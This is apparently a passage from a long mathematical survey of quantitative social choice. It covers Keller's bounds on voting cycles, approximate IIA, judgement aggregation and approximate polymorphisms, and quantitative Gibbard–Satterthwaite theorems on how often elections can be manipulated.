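Keller's example shows why unbalanced rules can't have a linear bound. Society always ranks b above a. By default, it also ranks b above c and c above a, but enough opposing voters can reverse either ranking. The threshold is set so that voters overturn each default in a fraction ε of elections. The rule is at distance ε from a tiered one, because always ranking b above c would put b first in every election.

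A cycle occurs only when both defaults are overturned in the same election, that is, when c has a landslide over b and a has a landslide over c. Voters' answers to the two questions are negatively correlated, so one landslide makes the other less likely, and the probability of both is less than the ε² it would be if they were independent.

A short calculation gives the exponent. In a large electorate, treat the two vote totals as normal variables with variance 1 that must each exceed t. One of them does so with probability of about exp(−t²/2), which is therefore roughly ε. For both to exceed t, their sum must exceed 2t. Since the correlation is −1/3, the sum has variance 4/3, and it exceeds 2t with probability of about

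exp(−(2t)²/(2 × 4/3)) = exp(−3t²/2),

or ε³. The approximation omits logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01, cycles occur in about three elections in a million, compared with one in 10,000 if the landslides were independent.

This example nearly attains the ε³ lower bound from reverse hypercontractivity, so Keller's theorem is tight up to logarithmic factors. If the threshold is unanimity, the only profile with a cycle is the one where every voter ranks a, c, b. This case attains the minimum allowed by the exact theorem, one bad profile in 6^n.

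The example works because one of the pairs has a permanent winner. Keller also considers the smallest distance between any pair's verdict and any constant or dictatorial verdict. If this distance is ε, the probability of a cycle is at least a constant times a power of ε, where the exponent approaches 9/8 as ε shrinks. The exponent converges slowly and is still about 1.4 at ε = 0.01. When no pair is exactly constant or dictatorial, the probability of a cycle is at least of order 0.458^n, so for large n the cycles can't all be in a single profile.

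### Relaxing IIA instead of transitivity

All these proofs need IIA to hold exactly, because they use it to split a rule into a separate yes-or-no function for each pair of alternatives. Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, keep transitivity and relax a version of IIA. They study a range of settings between choosing a single winner and producing a full ranking, and prove robust versions of their theorems, in which the impossibility persists when a rule satisfies most of the constraints. They use the representation theory of the symmetric group, a kind of Fourier analysis for permutations that can therefore handle whole rankings.

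For Arrow's own setting, Nisan's argument now gives an explicit rate. It turns a rule F that always returns a ranking, and violates IIA at a rate of at most η on each pair, into a rule G that satisfies IIA exactly. With three alternatives, the two differ on at most 3η of profiles, and G can have a cycle only there. If F is at distance ε from every tiered rule, Keller's theorem applied to G gives

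3η ≥ C(ε − 3η)³,

so η must be at least of order ε³.

The cubic bound can't be improved here either. If we change Keller's example to return a fixed ranking whenever it would produce a cycle, the resulting rule is always transitive and violates IIA only about as often as the original produced cycles.

If F itself has cycles with some probability p, the argument still works with p + 3η in place of 3η on the left. Keller had asked for a theorem that relates cycles to a rule's distance from IIA. This is a modest answer, since it implies nothing once violations of IIA are more common than about ε³.

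### Scoring how badly a rule violates IIA

Unlike η, the IIA score of Sana and colleagues reflects how severe the violations are. With k candidates, each removed in turn, the score is

1 − (total number of pairs that change order)/(k(k−1)(k−2)/2).

Their example is the 2022 council election in Renfrewshire's Ward 2, which had five candidates. Removing one leaves six pairs, so across the five removals 30 pairs could change order. Their results for five rules were:

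| Rule | Pairs that change order, out of 30 | IIA score | Unanimity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 2-approval (a point for each voter's top two) | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3-approval (a point for each voter's top three) | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

All five rules put the same candidate first, so here the scores reflect differences lower down the ranking.

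The unanimity score is based on M, the share of voters who agree with society's order on the pair where agreement is lowest. The score is 1 if M is at least one half and M/(1 − M) otherwise, so it is zero only if society contradicts a unanimous electorate on that pair. A score of 0.44 means that only about 31% of voters agreed with society's order on that pair.

Borda also did best on the artificial profiles that Sana and colleagues generated from a model where some candidates are stronger than others. In the Scottish data, elections with more candidates had higher IIA scores. This may be partly arithmetic, since one changed pair lowers the score by 1/30 of a point with five candidates and 1/360 with ten. Sana and colleagues avoid calling either condition a fairness axiom, because stability and majority rule can conflict with other goals, such as representing minorities in proportion to their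 numbers.

Sana and colleagues also state what they call a quantitative Arrow theorem, which says that a rule is a dictatorship if and only if its IIA score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0 on every profile. They prove it by noting that these conditions are the same as ordinary IIA and unanimity, then applying Arrow's theorem. The result therefore has no consequences for a rule whose IIA score is 0.99 on even one profile.

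A stronger proof could not show that every rule with scores close to 1 is close to a dictatorship, at least if closeness means agreeing on most profiles. Consider a rule that copies voter 1's ranking of ten candidates, except that the other voters decide the order of her bottom two by majority. Removing a candidate can change the order of the remaining candidates only if it is one of those two, and then at most one pair changes. The IIA score is therefore at least 0.994 on every profile, and the rule respects unanimity. But under impartial culture, its ranking differs from voter 1's in half of all elections. Adding more candidates brings the minimum score even closer to 1.

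With three candidates, averaging the score over random profiles gives a nontrivial lower bound on how far it falls short of 1. Removing a candidate leaves a two-way contest, and the rule's results in the three possible contests satisfy IIA. Whenever those results form a cycle, the full ranking must disagree with at least one of them, and each disagreement lowers the score by a third of a point. Borda and plurality both reduce to majority voting when two candidates remain, so in large electorates under impartial culture their average score can't exceed 1 − 0.088/3, or about 0.971. For a rule at distance ε from every tiered rule, Keller's theorem implies that the average score falls short of 1 by at least a constant times ε³.

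## Which other consistency conditions resist weakening

A cycle is one instance of a wider problem: a group that votes separately on connected questions can give answers that contradict one another. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, describes a court version that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager raised in 1986. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

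| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority finds a contract, a breach and no liability. Researchers call this the doctrinal paradox.

Majority voting often produces this contradiction. Suppose the judges on a large panel answer the first two questions by independent coin flips. Only about a quarter of them vote for liability, so the majority almost never does. But majorities find both a contract and a breach about a quarter of the time. The court therefore contradicts itself in about 25% of cases, compared with 8.8% for cycles.

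### Constraints and polymorphisms

Suppose a group has to answer m yes-or-no questions, and a constraint lists the consistent combinations of answers. For the court, the third answer must be yes exactly when the first two are. For rankings of three alternatives, the three pairwise answers must not all be the same.

Each voter gives a consistent combination of answers to m questions. The group settles question j by applying a function fⱼ to the votes on that question alone. This extends IIA to arbitrary questions. The functions f₁, …, fₘ form a polymorphism if the group's answers are consistent whenever every voter's answers are. They form an approximate polymorphism if the group's answers are consistent with probability at least 1 − δ when each voter draws her combination independently from a fixed distribution. The term "polymorphism" comes from universal algebra. *Generalized polymorphisms*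 (2023) notes that polymorphisms are also used there in the modern approach to Schaefer's theorem on which logical constraint problems computers can solve efficiently.

In this language, Arrow's theorem for three alternatives states that the only polymorphisms that respect unanimity are dictatorships. The court's constraint also allows some rules that are not dictatorships. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that a court using one non-constant function for all three questions must be an oligarchy, in which the court says yes only if every judge in some fixed set does. The only other option, for a court that uses different functions, is to reject one premise and liability in every case and decide the other premise by any rule.

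### The linearity test

The third instance comes from computing. A parity function takes a string of n bits and returns 1 if the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd. These are exactly the functions that satisfy f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed a quick check for programs meant to compute such a function, which picks x and y at random and tests whether the equation holds. The positions in the string correspond to the voters, and the constraint on the three answers is c = a ⊕ b.

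The Fourier expansion gives a short proof that the check works. If we write bits as signs, ⊕ becomes multiplication. We then expand f(x), f(y) and f(xy), multiply the expansions and average over x and y. Every term averages to zero unless it has the same set S in all three expansions, which leaves the sum of the cubed coefficients c(S)³. If the check fails with probability δ, this average is 1 − 2δ. Since the squares of the coefficients sum to 1, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the largest coefficient, so some c(S) is at least 1 − 2δ. Therefore f agrees with the parity function on S for all but at most a fraction δ of inputs. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument for parities of more than two strings.

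This is the standard example of property testing, where random samples replace a full check. A program that takes 30-bit inputs has over a billion possible inputs. If it differs from every parity function on more than 1% of them, each check fails with probability above 1%, so 300 checks will detect the difference with probability about 95%.

Nehama points out that consistency and independence are easy to test separately. If a rule gives inconsistent answers on a fraction δ of profiles, we can make it consistent by changing its answers on those profiles. But this repair may make the verdict on one question depend on votes about another. So we must prove that a rule that almost always passes both tests is close to one that always passes both. Where that holds, weakening the conditions yields nothing new, since every rule that nearly satisfies them is an exact solution with a few outputs changed.

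### A court of any size

Nehama proved this for the court, but with a bound that depends on the number of judges. His main step considers a judge who finds no valid contract. She votes against liability whatever she thinks about the breach, so changing her vote on the breach doesn't change the court's verdict on liability. If that change flips the court's verdict on the breach, and the court has found a valid contract even though she didn't, then the court contradicts itself either before or after the change. So for each judge, the product of her influence on the breach verdict and the probability that the court finds a contract when she doesn't is at most 4δ.

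A court that rarely contradicts itself can therefore have only two kinds of judge: those whose "no" on a premise the court almost never overrides, and those with very little influence. Many small influences can add up, so to keep their total small, Nehama needs δ to be below a constant times ε⁴/n². With 100 judges and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constant, this means the court must contradict itself in fewer than one in 100 million cases. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, quote his bound in a form equivalent to ε³/n, which also approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

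Filmus and colleagues removed the dependence on n for courts that use one function f throughout. They showed that for every ε there is a δ, the same for all n, such that a court with fewer than a fraction δ of contradictions is ε-close to an oligarchy or a constant. In property testing, Michal Parnas, Dana Ron and Alex Samorodnitsky had proposed to recognise dictatorships by checking that f outputs yes half the time and satisfies the court's constraint on random inputs, but they couldn't prove that this worked. The result of Filmus and colleagues implies that it does, because the only oligarchy that outputs yes half the time has a single member.

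Chase and colleagues later extended Nehama's argument from one judge to many. Their proof redraws the breach votes of all the judges who find no contract, about half the panel, which leaves the votes on liability unchanged. If no judge has much influence and the breach verdict isn't almost certain in advance, a theorem called "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" implies that the verdict usually remains uncertain even when half the votes are known. Redrawing the other half then flips the verdict with a probability that doesn't depend on n, and whenever the court has found a contract, a flip implies a contradiction. So a court with very few contradictions must be close to a rule that depends on a bounded number L of judges.

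The last step uses the fact that L judges can answer the two premises in only 4^L ways, all equally likely. A rule that fails with probability below 1/4^L therefore never fails. With five judges, for example, a failure rate below 1 in 1,024 must be zero.

### When a weaker constraint admits new rules

The court must find liability when it accepts both premises, and must not find it otherwise. Filmus and colleagues also considered courts that meet only part of this constraint. The voting rule must still be close to an oligarchy or a constant if (1) extra yes votes never turn a yes into a no, (2) the court rarely finds liability without accepting both premises, and (3) once the court has found a contract, its probability of finding liability is about the same whatever the exact votes on the contract were.

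If that probability only has to stay above some minimum, more rules qualify. One is majority vote among three fixed judges, which is not an oligarchy. It never finds liability without finding both premises, and when it finds a contract, it finds liability at least a quarter of the time. Under the theorem, the court is still limited to rules that depend on a few judges, but any such rule qualifies as long as changing a vote from no to yes never changes the outcome from yes to no.

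Majority voting doesn't gain much from keeping both directions and accepting frequent failures. The court could decide the premises by majority and lower the threshold for liability, since only about a quarter of judges will vote for it. Chase and colleagues show that the best threshold cuts contradictions from 25% to about 18.5%. To do noticeably better, a court must use a function correlated with the parity of some small set of judges' votes.

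### The NAND counterexample

Chase and colleagues studied every constraint where the last answer is a function g of the others. They asked when aggregating the voters' conclusions gives the same result as aggregating their views on each premise and then applying g. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman had already found the exact solutions. If the group aggregates every answer with the same function f, and neither f nor g is constant or just copies or reverses one input, then f and g must both be ANDs, both be ORs, or both be parities or their negations.

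Approximate solutions are not always close to exact ones. For a counterexample, suppose the court replaces "Is he liable?" with "Does he go free?". The answer is now yes unless both premises hold, which logicians call NAND. If the court must use the same function for all three questions, the only exact solutions are dictatorships.

Now consider this rule. If at most 60% of the panel votes yes on a question, the court says yes only if judges 1 and 2 both do. If more than 60% votes yes, the court says yes if either of them does. With random votes on the premises, this works out as follows:

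| Question | Panel voting yes | The court says yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | about 50% | judges 1 and 2 both say yes |
| Breach? | about 50% | judges 1 and 2 both say yes |
| Does he go free? | about 75% | judge 1 or judge 2 says yes |

The court finds both premises only when judges 1 and 2 each accept both. In that case neither votes to free the defendant, and he stays liable. Otherwise at least one of them rejects a premise and votes to free him, so he goes free. The rule can fail only when the share of yes votes falls on the wrong side of 60%, which for 1,000 judges happens in fewer than one case in five billion. Yet on each premise the rule differs from judge 1 in a quarter of cases, when she says yes and judge 2 says no, and it agrees with no other judge more often.

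So the weaker condition does admit a rule that is far from every exact solution, but the rule is rather familiar. An oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 finds the defendant liable only when both vote for liability, so when the question is reworded to ask whether to free him, it answers yes if either judge votes yes. The rewording turns an AND into an OR, which is why requiring a single function for both wordings excluded the oligarchy. The switching rule restores it, because the number of yes votes indicates which question the court is answering.

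The remedy is to allow different functions on different questions. Using AND on both premises and OR on the conclusion is then an exact solution. The switching rule is close to this solution on each question, if we measure closeness on the votes that question typically receives. Chase and colleagues proved that every approximate solution with a single f is close to an exact solution with one function for the premises and another for the conclusion. Only NAND and its counterpart NOR need this extra freedom. When g outputs yes exactly half the time, votes on the conclusion look like votes on the premises, so a single function cannot use the votes to switch between rules.

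### Every constraint on yes-or-no questions

Alekseev and Filmus (2025) proved the general theorem in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*. It applies to any constraint on m yes-or-no questions and any distribution that gives every consistent combination a positive probability. For every ε there is a δ, independent of the number of voters, such that if f₁, …, fₘ violate the constraint with probability at most δ, then some exact solution g₁, …, gₘ has each gⱼ ε-close to fⱼ. The theorem covers the court, the linearity test and Mossel's result on rankings. It doesn't need impartial culture, but voters must still draw their answers independently.

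Alekseev and Filmus compare the simplest case of their proof to the triangle removal lemma, which says that if a large network contains few triangles, deleting few links is enough to remove them all. They first choose a bounded set of voters such that, once those voters' answers are fixed, usually no other voter has much influence. They then change verdicts that are almost always no to always no. If any violation remained after this change, the original functions would have violated the constraint with probability above δ.

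The exact solutions determine whether this is an impossibility. When two questions must receive opposite answers, for example, there is no impossibility to weaken, because the group can use any function on the first question and the mirror-image function on the second (*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, 2025).

Dokow and Holzman found which constraints leave only dictatorships when the group must respect unanimity. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (2015), by Mario Szegedy and Yixin Xu, gives Dokow and Holzman's criterion. The constraint must be "totally blocked", which roughly means that chains of forced inferences lead from any answer on any question to any answer on any other. Rankings meet this criterion, since two yeses force a no and two noes force a yes. The court's constraint doesn't, because a no on a premise never forces a yes, and this allows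 oligarchies in which each member can veto a yes.

The constraint must also not be a system of parity equations, or the parity of three voters' answers would satisfy it. There is a quicker way to check a particular case. If a constraint allows both answers on every question and has a unanimous solution other than a dictatorship, then at least one of these works:

- the majority of three voters
- the parity of three voters
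- a rule for two voters that uses AND on some questions and OR on the rest

### Sorting objects into categories

Filmus (2026) studied a problem in which each voter sorts m objects into k categories, leaving no category empty. The group classifies each object separately and must also leave no category empty. François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin had shown that, when k is at least three, only dictatorships meet these conditions and respect unanimity.

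Suppose ten reviewers sort four papers into three conference sessions. If all ten agree on a paper, the organisers follow them, so the rule respects unanimity. Otherwise, they put paper 1 in session 1, paper 2 in session 2 and papers 3 and 4 in session 3. If reviewers choose sessions independently and uniformly at random, all ten agree on a given paper with probability 1 in 19,683, so the rule leaves a session empty in fewer than one case in 4,900. But it disagrees with any given reviewer on about two-thirds of the papers. Like the rule built on a fixed ranking, it is close to an exact solution that violates unanimity, here a fixed schedule.

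Filmus therefore had to find all the exact solutions without assuming unanimity. Except when there are two objects and two categories, there are only two types. Either the group copies one voter, perhaps with the category names permuted, or every category has at least one object that is always assigned to it. His quantitative theorem applies to distributions that treat the categories alike. If a rule almost never leaves a category empty, and no object lands in the same category almost every time, then the rule is close to copying one voter, up to a permutation of the category names.

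The proof depends on whether there are more objects than categories. If there are, each object has some valid classification in which it can move to any other category without leaving its old one empty. Alekseev and Filmus call such constraints flexible, and for these they extended their theorem to any finite set of answers. If the numbers are equal, moving any object empties its category, and Filmus needed a separate argument.

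He also considered voters who say, for each pair of objects, whether the two belong together. Each answer is yes or no, so the general theorem applies. If a rule almost always produces a coherent grouping, and no pair is almost always kept apart, the rule must be close to an oligarchy that joins two objects when all its members do.

A different kind of weakening lets the group give no answer. Dokow and Holzman showed that if voters submit full rankings but society may leave some pairs unranked, the rules that respect unanimity are oligarchies instead of dictatorships. According to Filmus, the approximation theorem also covers this setting. It doesn't yet give a quantitative impossibility, because there is no general classification of the exact solutions without unanimity.

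### Open cases and the size of δ

Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that their theorem holds for every constraint with finitely many possible answers. The simplest case beyond their methods has three questions, each answered 0, 1 or 2, and the answers must not sum to a multiple of 3. Whatever the first two answers are, one value of the third breaks the constraint, so the constraint isn't flexible. Another open problem is whether a rule that uses the same function on two questions with identically distributed votes always has a nearby exact solution that also uses one function for both.

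The known values of δ vary enormously:

| Constraint | Guaranteed failure rate at distance ε |
|---|---|
| Parity equation, as in the linearity test | a constant times ε |
| Ranking three alternatives | a constant times ε³ |
| Constraints where changing a yes to a no never does harm | exponentially small in a power of 1/ε |
| Last answer is a function of the others | doubly exponentially small |
| Any constraint on yes-or-no questions | one over a tower of exponentials |

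An example of the third row is a budget that can pay for at most one of two projects. Chase and colleagues only sketch the argument behind the fourth row, and they have polynomial bounds for some functions, including the majority of three premises. In the last row, the tower gets taller as ε shrinks. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five twos is a number with 19,729 digits.

The tower-type bounds probably reflect the method of proof. Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the true δ is polynomial in ε, or even proportional to it. Keller's example for rankings has a failure rate of only about ε³, so δ can't be proportional to ε for every constraint, though it could still be polynomial. The same example contradicts Filmus's description of the dependence in Mossel's theorem as linear.

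## The quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the size of its bounds

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one manipulable profile exists, so a voting rule could still be safe in practice if such profiles are very rare or if voters can't work out which lie to tell. Researchers explored the second possibility first, and doubts about it led to the quantitative theorems.

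### Hard to manipulate in the worst case

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed to protect elections by making manipulation hard to compute. They first found that it is easy under plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's method, which scores candidates by the pairwise contests they win minus those they lose. Suppose a voter knows all the other ballots and wants c to win. She puts c first, then fills each next place with any remaining candidate who can take it without preventing c from winning. If at some point no candidate fits, no ballot would elect c. With 20 candidates she checks at most 190 placements, although there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible ballots.

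This procedure fails under "second-order Copeland", a tie-breaking rule from chess tournaments, because moving a candidate up the ballot can help a rival who has beaten him. The rule picks the tied candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot under this rule is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none known.

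Bartholdi and colleagues encode a logic puzzle as a tournament. The puzzle is to choose which variables are true so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause has a form such as "X or Y or not Z". The tournament has one candidate for each clause, one for each variable, one for each variable's negation, and a candidate c. Only the contests between each variable and its negation remain. Each clause candidate has beaten the three candidates named in its clause and is three tie-break points behind c, so it catches up only if all three win their last contests. If we treat the loser of each remaining contest as true, c wins outright exactly when every clause contains at least one true term. Choosing the remaining results so that c wins is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. They then show that a single voter deciding how to fill in her ballot can face the same problem.

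According to *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), researchers had found this kind of protection against a single manipulator in only two other natural rules, ranked pairs and a version of the single transferable vote. The protection may also be weaker than it looks, because an NP-complete problem needs only some hard cases, and the elections that are hard to manipulate might never occur. For example, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, but it is easy when the numbers are small.

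Several studies then found that manipulation is easy for typical votes. Friedgut and colleagues point out that these studies covered particular families of rules and manipulation by groups. They wanted a theorem about single voters that would apply to every reasonable rule.

### Three theorems

Two kinds of rule are strategyproof. In one, a fixed voter gets her favourite from a fixed list of alternatives. In the other, only two alternatives can ever win, and extra support never hurts either of them. Under impartial culture, three theorems bound the share of manipulable profiles for rules at distance ε from solutions like these:

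| Theorem | Rules covered | Share of profiles that are manipulable |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | k = 3 | at least Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n for neutral rules |
| Isaksson and colleagues | neutral rules, k ≥ 4 | at least ε²/(10⁴·n³·k³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | all rules, k ≥ 3 | at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹·n⁶⁷·k¹⁶⁶) |

The first row follows from their bound on the chance that a random misreport succeeds, since a voter can gain by misreporting only at a manipulable profile.

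A rule is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike. Neutrality often conflicts with treating all voters alike. Mossel and Rácz quote a theorem that a rule for n voters and k alternatives can do both only if k is not a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1. With 100 voters and four alternatives, no rule can do both, because 4 is itself a divisor of 100. A neutral rule must then give some voters a special role, for instance by letting voter 1 break ties.

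Some elections are also designed to treat alternatives differently. A search engine in child-safe mode can't return certain pages, however highly they rank. In 2010 a dead man on the ballot for the New York State Senate received 828 votes, and no sensible rule would have let him win.

### From manipulation to cycles

Friedgut and colleagues reduce the problem for three alternatives to the quantitative Arrow theorem. They show that a rule with few manipulations nearly satisfies a form of IIA and can therefore be turned into a pairwise rule with few cycles.

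If every voter's preference between a and b is fixed, each voter can only put c above both, between them or below both. If a wins and one voter then moves c down, a should still win. Suppose the winner changes to some t instead. If the voter preferred t to a before the move, moving c down was a profitable lie. Otherwise, she prefers a to t after the move, and moving c back up would be a profitable lie.

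If manipulations are rare, the set of profiles where a wins is nearly closed under moving c down, and so is the set where b wins. Theodore Harris proved that two sets that are exactly closed in this way overlap at least as much as two independent events of the same sizes. But these sets can't overlap, because a and b can't both win. So for most ways of fixing the preferences between a and b, one of the sets must be small. If we draw a random profile and then redraw it with those preferences fixed, the probability that the winner changes from a to b is at most six times the sum of the voters' chances of a profitable random misreport.

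The next step turns the voting rule F into a pairwise rule G that satisfies IIA, much as in Nisan's argument. G ranks a above b if F elects a more often than b among all profiles that keep each voter's preference between the two unchanged. On most profiles, G ranks F's winner above each of the others, which rules out a cycle when there are three alternatives. If the voters' chances sum to s, G has a cycle with probability at most 3√(6s).

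Finally, G is nearly as far from the tiered rules as F is from dictatorships and from rules with two possible winners, so by Keller's theorem G produces a cycle with probability at least a constant times ε³. We square this to undo the square root, which gives the ε⁶ in the bound on s. For neutral rules, we can use Kalai's linear bound instead and get ε².

The general bound also contains Keller's very small constant. Friedgut and colleagues suggest using Mossel's polynomial bound instead, which gives a sum of at least C″ε⁶/n⁶. They put C″ at about 10^(-8), but substituting Mossel's 1/36,000 into their formula gives about 2 × 10^(-13). With this smaller value, the bound for 100 voters and ε = 0.1 guarantees, at best, that one profile in about 10^33 is manipulable.

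Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan couldn't extend the first step of their proof to more than three alternatives, so a different approach was needed. The case k = 3 also had no bearing on the computational hardness of manipulation, since a voter can try all six possible ballots.

### Where three winners meet

Isaksson and colleagues treat profiles as points in a network and join two points if they differ in one voter's ranking. The voting rule divides the network into regions, one for each winner. A manipulable profile must be on a boundary between regions, since a false ranking can only help a voter if it changes the winner.

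A boundary between two regions need not contain any manipulable profiles. If majority vote decides between a and b, for example, no voter can gain by changing the winner with a false ballot. Manipulable profiles arise where three regions meet. Suppose two voters can each affect the outcome, and together can produce three different winners, while everyone else's ballots stay fixed. This gives a two-voter rule that has three possible winners and is not a dictatorship, so by the ordinary Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem there is a manipulable profile that differs from the original in at most those two ballots. The quantitative proof therefore applies the exact theorem repeatedly to pairs of voters, and must also show that there are many profiles where this is possible.

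The proof adapts the method of canonical paths, which gives a lower bound on the size of the boundary of a set A in a network. We choose one path from every point in A to every point outside it. Each path must cross the boundary. If no boundary point lies on more than r of the paths, the number of boundary points is at least the number of paths divided by r.

If a neutral rule is at distance ε from every dictatorship, one voter can often switch the winner between a and b, and a different voter can often switch it between c and d. This step requires four alternatives. Here each path runs between boundaries, from two neighbouring profiles where a wins one and b wins the other to two neighbouring profiles where c wins one and d wins the other. The path changes the other voters' ballots one at a time, first keeping everyone's order of a and b fixed, then keeping everyone's order of c and d fixed.

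Somewhere along the path the winners must stop being a and b. Suppose the winner changes from a to b when one voter changes her ballot but still ranks a and b in the same order. Then she would gain by submitting one of the two ballots when the other is her true ranking. Otherwise a third winner has appeared, and by the exact theorem there is a manipulable profile nearby. So every path leads to a manipulable profile, and it remains to check that not too many paths lead to the same one.

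The count gives a share of at least ε²/(2n³k⁶(k!)²). The ε² comes from multiplying the sizes of the two boundaries. The n³ in the denominator comes from one factor of n for each boundary and one for the length of the paths.

The factor (k!)² appears because a single step can replace a ballot with any other. To remove it, Isaksson and colleagues allow only swaps of two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot. If such a swap changes the winner from a to b, and the swapped alternatives are not a and b, the profile before or after the swap is manipulable. Where the path passes from one boundary to the other, a, b, c and d are next to each other on both relevant ballots. The voter who gains can therefore do so by rearranging four adjacent alternatives, which leads to the bound with k³⁰. The bound with factorials is still stronger for up to 19 alternatives.

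### Without neutrality

When a rule is not neutral, the two large boundaries may share an alternative. Voter 1 might often be able to switch the winner between a and b, and voter 2 between a and c, while no fourth alternative ever wins. Mossel and Rácz's proof requires many profiles where both voters have this power at once.

The proof groups the profiles by how every voter ranks a against b. In some groups voter 1 can switch the winner on nearly every profile, so her power depends almost entirely on these rankings. If such groups account for much of her power, and the corresponding groups for a and c account for much of voter 2's, reverse hypercontractivity ensures that both voters have power on the same profile often enough, as it did for Ann and Bob in Arrow's theorem. The exact theorem then gives a manipulable profile.

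In the remaining groups, voter 1 can switch the winner on some profiles but not on others. Many profiles then lie on the boundary, where changing one ballot removes her ability to switch the winner. Such a profile usually has a manipulable profile next to it. The exception is when the other ballots, while they stay fixed, make voter 1 a dictator over three or more alternatives. But because the rule as a whole is far from a dictatorship, the set of profiles where she dictates also has a large boundary, and there are manipulable profiles close to it.

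Most of the exponent 67 comes from a final step that many rules don't need. Up to this step, the proof uses a rule's distance from the class of all rules that depend on one voter or have at most two possible winners. Some rules in this class are manipulable, such as the rule that always elects voter 1's second choice, since she can rank her favourite second. Mossel and Rácz therefore prove that a rule within α of this class is either within 100n⁴k⁸α^(1/3) of a strategyproof rule or manipulable on at least a share α of profiles. The distance to a strategyproof rule is at most ε when α = ε³/(10⁶n¹²k²⁴). Substituting this α into their bound from before the final step, α⁵/(10⁹n⁷k⁴⁶), puts n⁶⁷ in the denominator, since 5 × 12 + 7 = 67.

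Plurality and other common rules are also far from the larger class, so the bound with n⁷ already applies to them. For up to 14 alternatives, a simpler theorem in the same work gives an even stronger bound, a share of at least ε⁵/(4n⁷k¹²(k!)⁴).

### The bounds in numbers

The exact theorem guarantees one manipulable profile among (k!)^n, and a quantitative bound should at least beat that. For 100 voters and ε = 0.1, the bounds compare as follows:

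| Bound | k | Guaranteed share | One profile in (k!)^n | Beats the exact theorem from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossel and Rácz, main theorem | 3 | 10^(-267) | 10^(-78) | about 395 voters |
| Mossel and Rácz, simpler theorem | 3 | 4 × 10^(-29) | 10^(-78) | 33 voters |
| Isaksson and colleagues, main theorem | 4 | 9 × 10^(-31) | 10^(-138) | 21 voters |
| Isaksson and colleagues, with factorials | 4 | 2 × 10^(-15) | 10^(-138) | 9 voters |

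The most general theorem therefore adds nothing to the exact theorem for a committee or a small parliament. When its bound first exceeds the exact theorem's, it guarantees only about one manipulable profile in 10^307. The simpler theorem guarantees a much larger share, but still a tiny one. Its bound would still allow a case in which a computer testing a billion random profiles per second needs 870 billion years on average to find a manipulable one.

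Actual rules can be manipulated far more often than these bounds guarantee. With 100 voters and three candidates, plurality is manipulable on about 15% of profiles. Its distance from the larger class is about 1/3, and at that distance the simpler theorem guarantees a share of only 1.5 × 10^(-26). Mossel and Rácz don't think their methods can produce tight bounds. It is also unclear whether the share falls or rises with the number of alternatives, k, since Isaksson and colleagues suspect that it may rise for neutral rules. Under plurality it rises at first, to about 20% with four candidates.

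### What the theorems imply for computational hardness

The polynomial form of the bounds matters more than their size, because it limits how hard manipulations can be to find. Isaksson and colleagues consider a neutral rule and a random profile. They choose a random voter and shuffle a random block of four adjacent alternatives on her ballot, and they show that this helps her with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴). Repeated attempts therefore find a manipulation in polynomial expected time, even as the number of alternatives grows. Mossel and Rácz prove the same for rules that are not neutral, with larger exponents.

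A voter who knows the other ballots and can compute the winner can search for a profitable lie. With 20 alternatives, her ranking has 17 blocks of four consecutive alternatives and 23 ways to rearrange each, so she can test all 391 rearrangements. On at least the guaranteed share of profiles, some voter who does this will find a profitable lie. This holds even for rules where finding the best lie is NP-complete.

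In *Election Manipulation*, Mossel and Rácz conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely", and the theorems establish this. They also describe manipulation as easy on average for any rule that is far from a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners, but the proofs don't show that. The theorems guarantee that manipulation is easy on some profiles, but those could be a small minority of the manipulable ones, and finding a lie that works on the others could still be hard.

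Friedgut and colleagues listed three reasons why computational hardness might still protect elections despite the result of Isaksson and colleagues. One was the restriction to neutral rules, which Mossel and Rácz removed. The two that remain are that real votes are not uniformly random and that perhaps only a few voters can find a lie that benefits them.

Someone who wants to show that a rule is manipulable can use the random search above, because they are free to choose the profile. A voter in a real election has to take the other ballots as given, and in a large electorate there will usually be no lie that benefits her.

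### How often one voter can manipulate a familiar rule

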